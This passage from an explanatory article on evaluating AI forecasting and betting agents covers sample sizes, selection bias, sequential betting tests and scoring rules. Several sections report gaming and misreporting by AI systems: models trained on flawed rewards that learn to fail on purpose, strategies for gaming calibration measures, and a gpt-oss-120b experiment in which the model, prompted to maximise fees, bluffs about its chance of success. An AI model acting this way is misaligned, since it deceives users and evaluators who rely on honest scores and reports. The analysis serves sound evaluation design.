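Every return is within two standard errors of zero. The gap between best and worst is 28 points, but four equally skilled bettors with independent results and these standard errors would show an average gap of about 23 points. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between assistants have wide intervals, but also call the differences in decision-making large and stable. That description fits the assistants' betting habits better than their profits. The gap between Claude and Grok in how often they bet against the favourite is more than eight standard errors, which shows that an evaluator can learn how an agent bets from far fewer decisions than it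 takes to learn whether its bets are profitable.

### Forecast scores

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov worked out how many forecasts an evaluator needs to show that an agent has a better Brier score than the market. Let *q* be the price, *c* the forecast, *p* the true chance, and *x* the outcome, 1 or 0. The agent's advantage on one forecast is

(*q* − *x*)² − (*c* − *x*)² = *q*² − *c*² + 2*x*(*c* − *q*)

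Only *x* is random, and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the advantage has a standard deviation of 2|*c* − *q*|√(*p*(1 − *p*)). This standard deviation is 0.15 when forecasts are 15 points from the price and events have a 50% chance of happening. If the evaluator uses a one-sided test at the 5% level, they need 348 resolved forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true average advantage of 0.02. They need 1,392 for an advantage of 0.01 and 5,567 for 0.005.

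An advantage of 0.02 is very large, though. If an agent forecasts 65% whenever the price is 50 cents, it has this advantage only if the events happen 64% of the time. A dollar bet on each event would then make a profit of 28 cents on average. An agent whose forecasts are exactly right but only five points from the price has an advantage of 0.0025, and the same test needs about 2,500 forecasts to detect it. In a simulation by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, three artificial agents that drew on the true probabilities beat the market by 0.003 to 0.005 over about 350 forecasts, but none of those results was statistically significant.

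Under the two researchers' formula, doubling a forecast's distance from the price doubles the standard error, even though they suggest that bolder forecasts reduce it. Bolder forecasts provide more evidence only when they are accurate, because doubling the distance then quadruples the average advantage.

For an accurate forecaster near even odds, the average Brier advantage is about δ² with a standard deviation of δ, and Kelly growth is about 2δ² with a standard deviation of 2δ. The ratio of average to standard deviation is the same, so it takes about as many forecasts to tell skill from luck with a Brier score as with a full Kelly bankroll that bets on every forecast. In practice, the Brier score works better because it also uses forecasts on which the agent bet little or nothing. For example, ChatGPT bet on 55 World Cup matches but gave probabilities for all 104.

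Uneven stakes also make a betting record less informative. At similar odds, a set of bets is about as informative as (sum of stakes)²/(sum of squared stakes) equal bets. If an agent places ten bets of 100 dollars and ninety of 10 dollars, its return is as noisy as the return on 33 equal bets. Unlike a forecast score, which depends only on the forecast and the outcome, trading profit also depends on when the agent sells and how prices move in the meantime.

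A system that often abstains provides little evidence of its skill. If it acts on one item in twenty, an evaluator needs about 7,000 items to collect 350 decisions. If two systems are each wrong on 10% of the questions they answer, the standard error of that rate is 4 points for a system that answers 50 out of 1,000 questions and 1 point for one that answers all 1,000. A forecast that copies the market price provides no evidence of skill. The evaluator can recover some of the missing evidence by asking for a probability, or a best guess, on every item the system declines.

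### Runs that share the same luck

The square-root rule assumes independent results, but each model's five KellyBench runs covered the same football season. Repeating the run averages out the luck in which strategy the model happens to build, but it can't average out a season with unusually few draws. If results from any two runs have a correlation of ρ, then *m* runs are worth

*m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

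independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, five runs are worth 1.7, and no number of reruns is worth more than two.

Grady and colleagues compared the models by pooling matchday returns from all five runs. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were clearly better than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5, but not distinguishable from each other. The researchers caution that pooling may overstate significance because the runs share a schedule. Testing on more seasons would help more than adding runs. KellyBench already includes three earlier seasons for training, though models may remember those results too.

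Related questions cause the same problem within one run. Each planned round of Foresight Arena has about seven markets. If the results within each round had a correlation of 0.2, 350 forecasts would give about as much information as 160 independent ones. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov recommend standard errors that treat related markets as a group, for instance by resampling whole groups instead of single forecasts.

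Comparing two agents on the same events can also be more precise, because luck that affects both equally cancels out. But then only the events on which they disagree help show which is better. The World Cup assistants chose different winners in eight of the 104 matches, splitting three to one each time, and all eight were close according to the market. Their totals of correct picks differed by at most three, which is almost no evidence of which assistant forecasts better.

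In share trading, much of the luck common to all agents comes from the market. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) separated the returns of ten trading agents into those from market movements, broad investment styles and the choice of individual shares. Every agent gained between 11% and 29% from the market and styles combined. Nine of the ten lost money through their choice of shares, and the tenth gained 0.2%.

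### The best of many strategies

Luck also looks like skill when someone tries many strategies and reports the best. If *N* strategies have no skill and independent results, the best one's expected distance above zero, in standard errors, is approximately

(1 − γ)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*N*e))

where γ is 0.577 and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For 20 strategies the answer is 1.9, and for 852 it is 3.2. After 100 flat bets near even odds, the best of 852 worthless strategies would therefore show a return of about 32%.

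The figure of 852 and the formula both come from *VST* (2026), a study of AI agents that search for trading signals. Its headline result was a median Sharpe ratio (average excess return divided by its standard deviation) of 0.71 for the top 20 of 852 candidate portfolios. *VST* warns that selection inflates this number. Many of the portfolios were probably similar, in which case chance would produce a less extreme best result than the formula implies.

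Language models make this problem worse because they can generate many candidates with little effort. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) observes that research on trading strategies found by language models often reports the best of many candidates without correcting for the search. On KellyBench, most models tested their strategies on past data and often found profits, but these disappeared when the models bet on the new season.

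Correcting for the number of attempts doesn't detect every false result. *What survives honest evaluation?* describes a strategy that was deliberately given information from the future. It had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and passed two standard corrections for selection. These corrections test whether luck could explain a result, so they don't detect results produced by leaked information.

### Betting against the claim of no edge

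A conventional significance test is valid only if the number of observations is fixed in advance. When there is no real effect, an evaluator who applies a 5% test at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result will still find an effect about 19% of the time. Yet people tend to watch a trading agent's results as they arrive, and want to stop early if the agent is clearly good or bad.

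*Testing by betting* (Shafer, 2021) proposes measuring the evidence against a claim by how much money someone makes betting against it. Its example is a weather forecaster who decides each day, on a whim, what to forecast. A sceptic starts with a dollar and bets at the odds the forecasts imply, never risking more than the money accumulated so far. If the sceptic has 1,000 dollars after a year or two, the forecasts are discredited. The money can be imaginary, but the sceptic must declare each bet before seeing the outcome.

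An evaluator can test a trading agent by betting against the claim that the agent has no edge, meaning that the contracts it buys pay out no more often than their prices imply. Suppose the agent buys contracts at 50 cents. The evaluator starts with one dollar and bets 20% of its current wealth, at even odds, that each contract will pay out.

| Contract | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
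| Result | win | win | loss | win | win | win | loss | win | win | win |
| Evaluator's wealth ($) | 1.20 | 1.44 | 1.15 | 1.38 | 1.66 | 1.99 | 1.59 | 1.91 | 2.29 | 2.75 |

If the agent has no edge, an evaluator starting with one dollar can't expect to gain, whatever the stakes. The chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is therefore at most 5%. If it were higher, an evaluator who stopped at 20 dollars would finish with more than one dollar on average, which is impossible in a fair game. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) uses the general version, in which the chance of ever reaching 1/α dollars is at most α, even if each stake depends on all earlier results.

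After ten contracts, the evaluator has 2.75 dollars. If the agent had no edge, the probability of the evaluator reaching that amount would be at most 36%. A conventional test gives such an agent a 5.5% chance of winning eight or more contracts out of ten. That looks like much stronger evidence, but it is valid only if the evaluator had planned to stop at ten. If the agent kept winning at the same rate, the evaluator would pass 20 dollars after about 30 contracts.

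The evaluator's wealth is also a likelihood ratio, as Shafer shows for betting scores in general. A 20% stake is the Kelly stake for someone who believes the agent wins 60% of the time. Each win multiplies the wealth by 0.6/0.5 and each loss by 0.4/0.5, so the final wealth measures how much better a 60% win rate explains the results than a 50% rate does. Kelly's rule therefore makes the evidence grow as fast as possible if the belief is right.

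Poor stakes can make the test useless, though not unfair to the claim. If the agent wins 55% of the time, an evaluator who stakes 20% of their current capital on each bet is betting twice the Kelly fraction and will typically gain nothing, however long the test lasts. With the correct stake of 10%, the evaluator needs about 600 bets on average to reach 20 dollars. A conventional one-sided test planned for about 610 bets would detect this edge 80% of the time. The betting test would reach 20 dollars by then in only about two thirds of cases, because it has to remain valid whenever the evaluator chooses to stop.

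The evaluator doesn't know the edge in advance, so much research concerns how to size the bets. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas base each bet on the results so far. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) adds a correction for the early bets, when few results are available. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) extends the method to tests in which the evaluator also chooses which questions to ask. If the evaluator gives some questions a very small chance of selection, the range of permissible bets shrinks.

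If an agent never borrows, its bankroll can serve as a rough test of the same kind. An agent without an edge has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying its bankroll by 20, and a bookmaker's margin only lowers that chance. The best of 25 runs on KellyBench gained 34%, but an agent without an edge could have up to a 75% chance of reaching that gain in any single run. For the 80% gain in Gu and colleagues' live trial, the bound is 55%. An evaluator might get stronger evidence from the same trades by choosing its own stakes.

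The method also offers a simple way to account for picking the best of many results. Shafer imagines a scientist who tests 20 factors at the 5% level and finds an effect only on the last. In betting terms, she bet a dollar on each test and won 20 dollars once, so she only got her money back. Likewise, if an evaluator divides one dollar equally among 852 strategies and all but the best lose everything, the best must multiply its share by 17,040 to reach 20 dollars.

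Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, use related methods to track the average difference between two forecasters' scores. The resulting intervals remain valid however often an evaluator checks the results, and don't require the forecasters' relative skill to stay constant. Choe and Ramdas compared the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 forecasts of baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The odds had better Brier scores, but this became clear only after about 10,000 games, or roughly four seasons.

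### Fewer trials with a real robot

Trials with physical robots are slow and expensive, so stopping early is valuable. *AnyRank* (2026) ranks several robot control policies using a method that stays valid whenever the evaluator stops. It also notes that hardware budgets often allow too few trials for the usual large-sample approximations.

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) uses bets to estimate a robot's average performance. Before each real trial, a collection of simulators predicts whether the result will be above or below the current estimate. The algorithm bets on that prediction, staking more when the predicted gap is large and the expected variation is small. The new estimate is an average of the real results, weighted by bet size. It has a lower expected squared error than a plain average only if the weighting reduces the variance by more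 than it adds in squared bias. Growing wealth is evidence that the simulators can predict something about the robot, but it isn't the probability that the weighted estimate is better.

In one experiment, a robot arm moved a small bucket to a target 102 millimetres away. The researchers treated the average error over all 119 trials as the true value, then tested how closely each method could estimate it from 30. The simulators were simple probability distributions that didn't model the arm at all. Most collections of them gave better estimates than the plain average, especially in later trials, but a collection skewed towards one end of the scale did not. The comparison covered 90 sets of 30 consecutive trials, all drawn from the same 119, so the sets overlap heavily and at most three could be separate.

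## Can a system raise its score by failing on purpose or picking easy tasks?

A longer test reduces the influence of luck, but it doesn't help if a system can score well without doing better work. The system might fail questions on purpose, skip the difficult ones or exploit a mistake in the scoring rule. This can also happen without the system intending it, because developers who train models on a flawed score, or use it to choose between models, will tend to get models that exploit the flaw.

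### Failing on purpose

A system that controls its own answers can get a perfect Brier score, log score and calibration error by writing gibberish and reporting a 0% chance of being right. A system that tries to answer correctly and accurately reports a 90% chance of being right averages a Brier penalty of 0.09. Failing on purpose therefore scores better than trying on every question where the outcome is uncertain.

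Adding a point for each right answer, as the combined score does, can remove the temptation. Whether this works depends on *k*, the weight of the Brier penalty relative to that point. A system that has probability *p* of being right, and reports it honestly, expects a reward of

*p* − *kp*(1 − *p*)

Deliberate failure earns zero. The slope of the expected reward with respect to the chance of success *p* is 1 − *k* + 2*kp*. If *k* is at most 1, the slope is never negative, so a better chance of success always brings a higher expected reward and the system should give its best answer. If *k* is above 1, the expected reward first falls as *p* rises, and it stays negative until *p* reaches 1 − 1/*k*.

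| Chance of being right | Brier penalty alone | Point and Brier, *k* = 1 | Point and Brier, *k* = 2 | Point and log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.09 | +0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 25% | −0.19 | +0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 75% | −0.19 | +0.56 | +0.38 | +0.19 |
| 90% | −0.09 | +0.81 | +0.72 | +0.57 |

At *k* = 2, a system can raise its score by failing on purpose every question on which its chance of success is below 50%. With the log score in the last column, that threshold is about 65%.

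*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proposed the version with *k* = 1 as a training reward and proved that it encourages both accuracy and honest confidence. The proof covers any proper score for which, at every confidence level *p*, the penalty for a right answer exceeds the penalty for a wrong one by at most the value of the correctness point. For the Brier score this excess is 1 − 2*p*, which is at most 1. For the log score it is ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), which grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, so no fixed correctness point is large enough.

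They tested the reward on a model with 7 billion parameters, using questions with some of the relevant text removed. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for training on correctness alone, and expected calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.03. On six other datasets, the calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained on correctness. That is a large improvement, but a user still couldn't assume the stated confidence was accurate.

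### What makes a reward safe

Tan and colleagues extended the proof to rewards in which the value of a right answer can itself depend on confidence. Let *f*(*c*) be the reward for a right answer at confidence *c*, and *g*(*c*) the reward for a wrong one. Their conditions are:

1. Honest reporting is optimal, which requires *c f*′(*c*) + (1 − *c*) *g*′(*c*) = 0.
2. As confidence rises, the reward for a right answer never falls and the reward for a wrong answer never rises.
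3. At confidence close to zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The second condition holds whenever honest reporting is optimal, so a developer mainly needs to check the other two. The third works because an honest system's expected reward rises with confidence at a rate of *f*(*c*) − *g*(*c*). This gap never shrinks as confidence increases, so if it isn't negative at zero confidence, it is never negative. For a Brier penalty of weight *k*, *f* is 1 − *k* and *g* is 0 at zero confidence, so *k* can again be at most 1. Rewards built by averaging the stated-threshold penalty over many thresholds also pass, because *f* and *g* are both 0 at zero confidence.

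The experiments showed that models learn to fail when the reward favours failure. Tan's team trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, on two sets of mathematics problems and two versions of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several texts. Training on the Brier score or the log score alone left accuracy at 0.03% or less on every dataset. The next table shows accuracy on a modified HotpotQA, in which the team removed two source texts at random, making some questions much harder.

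| Training reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Point and Brier, *k* = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Point and Brier, *k* = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Point and log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With *k* = 2, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as expected from the formula. In some cases, a model at the end of training replied "Unknown" with a confidence of zero.

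Models trained with the same reward did not always learn to fail on purpose. On the BigMath problems, accuracy barely changed, even on hard problems that the model solved only about 32% of the time. On DeepMath-103K, accuracy fell almost to zero, including on easy problems that a model trained for correctness solved 53% of the time. Tan and his colleagues do not establish what determines when a model finds the exploit. A trial run with no sign of deliberate failure is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe, and checking the conditions is more reliable.

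Selective failure can also be hard to notice because a model's overall accuracy may still rise during training if it gives up on hard questions but improves on easy ones. Evaluators can detect this by comparing the model's accuracy at each difficulty level with that of a model trained only for correctness, as in the table.

Developers who want the log score's heavy penalty for false certainty can limit the confidences a model may report. In one experiment, the lowest confidence the model could report was about 0.5%, and the log score had a weight of 0.19. The condition then held for every allowed report, and the model's accuracy stayed close to that of the model trained for correctness.

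Even a safe reward gives a system little incentive to try on very hard questions. With *k* = 1, an honest system's expected reward is *p*², where *p* is its chance of answering correctly. Raising *p* from 5% to 10% therefore adds only 0.0075 to the expected reward, compared with 0.05 under plain accuracy. If the reward also includes a small penalty for long answers or computing time, giving up could become the better choice again.

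Some developers do want a system to give up below a certain chance of success. If an abstention counts as a wrong answer with zero confidence, a Brier weight of *k* sets that threshold at 1 − 1/*k*, so a weight of 4 gives 75%. Tan and colleagues suggest another method, subtracting from each reward its value at the chosen threshold *t*, but this appears to put the threshold in the wrong place. With the *k* = 1 reward, an honest system would average (*p* − *t*)² and a system that gives up would get *t*², so giving up is better until *p* exceeds 2*t*.

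### Choosing the easy questions

A system that forecasts outside events usually can't make them fail, but it may be able to skip the hard ones. For each of several rules, the table compares agent A's Brier score when it answers everything with its score when it answers only the three items it is most sure of. Lower scores are better under every rule.

| Scoring rule | All ten items | Three surest |
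|---|---|---|
| Average over answered items | 0.162 | 0.006 |
| Total divided by ten, nothing added for skipped items | 0.162 | 0.002 |
| Total divided by ten, 0.25 for each skipped item | 0.162 | 0.177 |
| Total divided by ten, score of a 60% forecast for each skipped item | 0.162 | 0.194 |
| Average difference from B's score on the same items | −0.155 | +0.006 |

When a score counts successes, dividing by the total number of tasks, including skipped ones, prevents a system from raising its score by attempting only easy tasks, because a skipped task adds nothing. With a penalty such as the Brier score, this fixed denominator makes the problem worse, because a skipped task adds no penalty and so counts the same as a perfect forecast. Skipping then hurts the system's score only if the evaluator also fills in a default forecast for each skipped task.

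Comparing forecasters on the same items is another way to remove the advantage of easy questions. On the three items A was surest about, it does slightly worse than B, which was even more confident and also right. But A can still choose which items to compete on, and it gains most where B is badly wrong, as on the last two. If A can see B's forecasts in advance, it can pick items where B is likely to do badly instead of easy ones.

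Forecasters can also raise their relative scores by creating weak opponents. Sempere and Lawsen describe someone who opens many accounts and makes bad forecasts with them to improve the score of her main account. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains the peer score used on the forecasting site Metaculus, which is 100 times the difference between the logarithm of a forecaster's probability for the actual outcome and the average of the other forecasters' logarithms. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and everyone reports 70%. If one of ten rivals is instead a puppet account reporting 1%, every honest forecaster gains about 26 points on average. A developer could do much the same by entering several weak models in a contest that scores entrants against each other. Scoring entrants against a reference panel that the evaluator chooses in advance would prevent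 this.

Relative scoring also gives participants a reason to withhold useful information. One leading Metaculus forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen about commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after realising that sharing brought no benefit. The organisers of a tournament on AI progress ended up requiring at least three comments from each participant.

Adjusting for difficulty can also give forecasters a new reason to misreport. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) takes each Brier score, subtracts the mean score on that question and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose three rivals forecast 2%, 5% and 8%. Their Brier scores are about 19 times as far apart if the event happens as if it doesn't, so dividing by the standard deviation magnifies differences much more when it doesn't. A newcomer who believes the chance is 10% would get the best expected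 score by reporting 0.6%. This matters little in the 2020 study, which used the scores to label good and bad forecasters after the fact, but it would matter in a contest that announced the rule.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* uses a gentler adjustment that subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty and adds back the average difficulty. If the estimate doesn't depend on the outcome or on the forecaster's own report, honest reporting remains optimal. A forecaster can still gain by picking questions that are easier than estimated.

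### Compulsory participation

An evaluator can also forbid skipping, but KellyBench allows penny bets, so an agent could easily get around such a rule. A larger minimum stake would prevent this, but agents that correctly see no edge would lose money. If they had to stake 1% of the bankroll on each of 120 matchdays, at a bookmaker's margin of about 5%, they would lose roughly 6% of their money.

Requiring a probability for every question is cheaper, because a forecaster with nothing to add can report the base rate or the market price.

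Participation rules can still go wrong when forecasts stay open for months. Sempere and Lawsen examined a rule used by Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, which averages the Brier score over the time a question is open and multiplies it by the share of that time during which the forecaster took part. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year. If the event happens, those two weeks are the question's whole life. If it doesn't, they are only 2/52 of it. A forecaster who reports *c* for the first two weeks and zero afterwards therefore has an expected score of

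0.1(1 − *c*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *c*²

which is lowest at *c* = 0.74. Someone who believes the chance is 10% should report 74%. Dividing by the planned length of the question instead of its actual length would give both outcomes equal weight and make 10% the best report again.

Sempere and Lawsen found forecasts consistent with this incentive on a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, where the crowd's probability started very high. They doubt that forecasters consciously inflated the probability. People who treat their scores as feedback can pick up such a habit without working out the scoring formula.

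### A rule that always favours certainty

*VB* (Tripathi, 2026) tests whether models can judge what is visible in a photograph. For each claim, such as that a room number is clearly visible, a model answers true or false, or abstains, and states its confidence. A right answer scores the stated confidence, a wrong answer scores 0, and an abstention scores 0.25. Tripathi gives wrong answers 0 so that a model cannot score well by answering wrongly with low confidence. This rules out the exploit that ruined the models trained on the Brier score alone.

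The rule has a different flaw, which is that it rewards overstating confidence. A model that has probability *p* of being right and reports confidence *c* has an expected score of *pc*, which is highest at *c* = 1 whatever *p* is, because wrong answers score zero at any confidence. At *p* = 0.70, an honest report scores 0.49 on average and a claim of certainty scores 0.70. Under the combined score, the honest report still averages 0.49, but the claim of certainty averages only 0.40.

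The flaw changes rankings even if no model exploits it deliberately. On the ten answers in the first table, A would score 0.487 and B 0.576, only because B is more overconfident. An agent that always reported 100% would score 0.60.

The credit for abstaining doesn't help either. A model that reports full confidence should abstain only when its chance of being right is below 25%, but the items that count towards the main score are all true-or-false, so the likelier answer has at least a 50% chance. Two thirds of these items are true by design, so a model could score 0.667 by answering "true" with full confidence every time, without using the photographs. The benchmark's overall score would expose this trick but would not correct the incentive to overstate confidence. It includes another component, which checks whether a model that gets the original item right also responds correctly to small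 changes in the picture or question.

### Calibration measures that penalise honesty

On small tests, always reporting the base rate often gives a lower calibration error than forecasting honestly, sometimes by a wide margin. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, imagine events whose true chances are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster reports a different probability for each event, so each forecast forms its own group in the expected calibration error calculation. The success rate in a group of one is either 0 or 1, so the honest forecaster's error is at least 1/3. Someone who reports 50% for all of 100 such events would typically have an error of about 0.04. Always reporting 51% would also give a lower error than forecasting honestly, even though the average chance is 50%.

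Wider groups reduce the problem but don't remove it. Hartline and his co-authors prove that, for all the calibration measures known before theirs, replacing every forecast with the average forecast never increases the error, whatever the outcomes are.

When forecasts come one after another, a forecaster can also hide past bad luck. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a sequence of events that repeats in blocks of three. The first event is a fair coin toss, the second never happens and the third always does. An honest forecaster reports 50%, 0% and 100%. After 100 blocks, the number of heads is typically about five above or below the expected 50, so the 50% forecasts look slightly miscalibrated.

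A strategic forecaster avoids this by lying once in each block. If the coin lands heads, it also reports 50% for the event it knows won't happen; if tails, for the event it knows will. Exactly half of its 50% forecasts then come true, so its calibration is perfect. The trick shows up in the Brier score, where the penalty per block doubles from 0.25 to 0.50.

The incentive in this artificial example is widespread. Haghtalab's team prove that similar strategies exist under a common measure, smooth calibration error, for any series of independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. Over *T* events, an honest forecaster's total error grows at least in proportion to √*T*, while a strategic forecaster can make it grow far more slowly. Of the existing measures they surveyed, only proper scores always favour honesty. But proper scores can't show that a forecaster is calibrated, because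 even a perfect forecaster gets a penalty when events are uncertain.

They fix this by calculating the error on a random subset of the forecasts. The forecaster doesn't know which past errors count, so it gains little by compensating for them, and honest forecasting comes within a constant factor of the best possible result. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) studies measures based on the losses of people who act on forecasts. Some of these measures also favour dishonesty, but in those cases the forecaster gains by hedging against future uncertainty instead of covering up past errors.

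Hartline and colleagues completely remove the incentive to misreport when forecasts are made as a single batch. Their measure splits the forecasts at a probability threshold, totals the differences between forecast and outcome on each side, and adds the squares of the two totals. It averages this sum over all possible thresholds and divides by the square of the number of forecasts. The expected value is a bias term, which is zero for honest forecasts, plus a variance term that the forecaster can't change. For 100 events with chances between 1/3 and 2/3, the expected error is 0.00241 for honest forecasts and 0.00250 for constant forecasts of 50%.

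So honest reporting scores better, but only slightly. On the ten answers in the first table, A's error is 0.009 and B's is 0.101, while an agent that always reports 0.60 has an error of zero because 60% of these answers happen to be right. The measure no longer penalises a forecaster for distinguishing between items, but it still rewards this very little.

### Penalties for uniform confidence

In *The Metacognitive Probe*, Oliveira (2026) tries to prevent models from reporting the same confidence for every answer. In one task, the model answers 12 factual questions, and its score starts at 100 × (1 − Brier score). The task then deducts up to 20 points if the standard deviation of the confidences is too small and up to 10 if their range is too narrow. Oliveira is concerned about cases like Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reported 100% confidence on 11 questions and 95% on the other. An operator who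 sent answers below 80% confidence to a human reviewer would have caught none of its mistakes.

The penalties largely determine the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same confidence throughout, lost the full 30 points and scored 62. Without the deduction it would have scored 92, above Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 88 with no deduction. Flash scored 41. The grader marked four of its answers wrong, but two were correct and just worded differently from the answer key, such as "Lord Ismay" for "Hastings Ismay".

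These deductions also make honest reporting a poor strategy when questions are equally hard. A model with a 90% chance of answering each of the 12 questions correctly would honestly report 90% every time, and its expected score would be 91 before the deductions and 61 after them. If it instead reported 38% on one randomly chosen question, it would lose about two points but avoid both deductions under the thresholds planned for the next round, leaving an expected score of about 89.

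Keeping the thresholds secret, as Oliveira does in the main text, offers little protection against this. According to the paper, the next round will draw them at random, but only from 8 to 12 points for the standard deviation and 48 to 52 for the range. One report of 38% and eleven of 90% would satisfy every combination. A better test would mix questions that are easy for the model with ones that are hard for it. An honest model would then have to vary its confidence, and the Brier score would reward it for doing so without any extra penalty.

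## When does a system gain by overstating its confidence or overbetting?

A proper score gives a system reason to report its true confidence only if the system is rewarded for that score. Many systems are rewarded for something else, such as getting work or finishing first in a ranking. These systems can gain by overstating their confidence or staking too much, even if the evaluator's scoring rule has no flaw.

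### Paid for being chosen

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it. In its numerical example, a completed task is worth 1 to the user. She can do it herself, which always works but takes effort that lowers her payoff by 0.50, or pay the agent 0.10 whether or not it succeeds. She therefore gains by delegating only when the agent's chance of success is above 60%. The agent privately learns whether its chance is 85% (an easy task) or 15% (a hard one), and reports one of these two figures.

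The game has two rounds. Some agents always report honestly, while strategic agents report whatever they expect will earn them the most in fees. The user doesn't know which kind of agent she has, or whether most of its tasks are easy or hard for it. She sees how a task turns out only if she delegates it.

In the last round, a strategic agent no longer needs to protect its reputation, so it claims 85% on every task. It can also gain by overstating its confidence in the first round if the user expects every agent to tell the truth. Easy tasks fail 15% of the time, so she would attribute a failure after an 85% claim to bad luck. A strategic agent with a hard task could claim 85%, collect the fee and lose no trust. Honest reporting is therefore not an equilibrium (a situation in which nobody gains by changing strategy).

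If the user expects some bluffing, a failure can damage the agent's reputation. Let δ be the weight the agent gives to the first fee and 1 − δ the weight it gives to the second. A bluff on a hard task earns the first fee but fails 85% of the time. If one failure would lose the user's trust, the agent gains by bluffing on every hard task when δ > 0.85(1 − δ), which means δ must be above about 0.46. Below that, the agent bluffs only some of the time. It doesn't stop altogether, because the user would then attribute failures to bad luck, and a bluff would no longer risk the agent's reputation. An agent whose reputation would survive a failure bluffs on every hard task, so an agent can become less honest when users trust it.

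Calling an easy task hard pays only if the user reads the reports backwards, taking "15%" as at least as good a sign of an easy task as "85%". Let *h* be the share of honest agents, and let strategic agents report 85% on a share *u* of easy tasks and *v* of hard ones. The user then hears "85%" on *h* + (1 − *h*)*u* of easy tasks and (1 − *h*)*v* of hard ones. Reading the reports backwards makes sense only if the second figure is at least as large as the first, which requires

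*v* − *u* ≥ *h*/(1 − *h*)

The left side can't exceed 1, so *h* can't exceed one half. Under-reporting therefore happens only if the user believes that honest agents are a minority, and it always occurs alongside some bluffing on hard tasks.

### A model that knew its chances

Arghal and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, in the agent's role. They told it its true chance of success on each task, so poor self-knowledge could not explain a false report. Across 100 combinations of user beliefs and values of δ, the model claimed an 85% chance of success on 56% of hard tasks and on 98% of easy ones. Where the theory predicts a bluff on every hard task, the model bluffed on 72% of them. It seems to have underestimated how readily the user would delegate. When a high report was certain to win the job, the model put the chance of winning it at 68% on average.

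The rate ranged from 56% to 86% across five versions of the prompt. The prompt told the model that it was a strategic agent, that such an agent's report need not match the truth, and that it should maximise its payoff. The experiment therefore shows that the model will bluff when given this aim, but not how often agents would adopt the aim by themselves.

In a second experiment, the model had to judge its own chances of answering 478 multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly. The researchers asked each question both plainly and inside the game, and repeated many of them.

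| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Accuracy | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Mean confidence when right minus when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when confidence was 0.90 or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, but nearly two thirds of the increase came from lower accuracy. The researchers could not establish why accuracy fell, so the whole increase should not be called strategic. The loss of discrimination is more telling, because 56% of the reports in the game were exactly 1.0 and a user could learn much less from them. The study covers only the first round, with one model, one set of questions and no real user.

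This kind of bluffing is harder to correct than agent B's overconfidence, which relabelling could correct. When an agent reports 85% confidence on both easy and hard tasks, relabelling can't separate the easy tasks from the hard ones.

How much the user loses from this depends on the agent's ability. She averages 0.50 per task if she does everything herself. If 80% of tasks are easy for the agent, she averages 0.70 with an honest agent and 0.61 with one that always claims 85% confidence, if she believes it. If only 20% are easy, she averages 0.55 with the honest agent and 0.19 with the overclaiming one, so she would be much better off without it.

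The researchers estimate that a trusting user would lose 68% of what she could gain from an honest agent because of the model's bluffing. If she knew how often it bluffs, she would recover less than a third of that loss. Both figures depend partly on the assumption that strategic agents always bluff in the second round, where the researchers did not test the model and where about two thirds of the loss occurs.

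### Finishing first

A ranking rewards a system for being ahead of the others, however unlikely that was. Suppose that 16 agents with no skill each stake their whole bankroll on four fair bets at even odds, all independent of one another. Each agent has a 1/16 chance of winning all four and ending with 16 times its money, and otherwise it ends with nothing. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

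1 − (15/16)¹⁶ = 0.64

A seventeenth agent wins 60% of its bets and stakes the Kelly fraction, 20% of its bankroll, on each. Even if it wins all four bets, it only slightly more than doubles its money.

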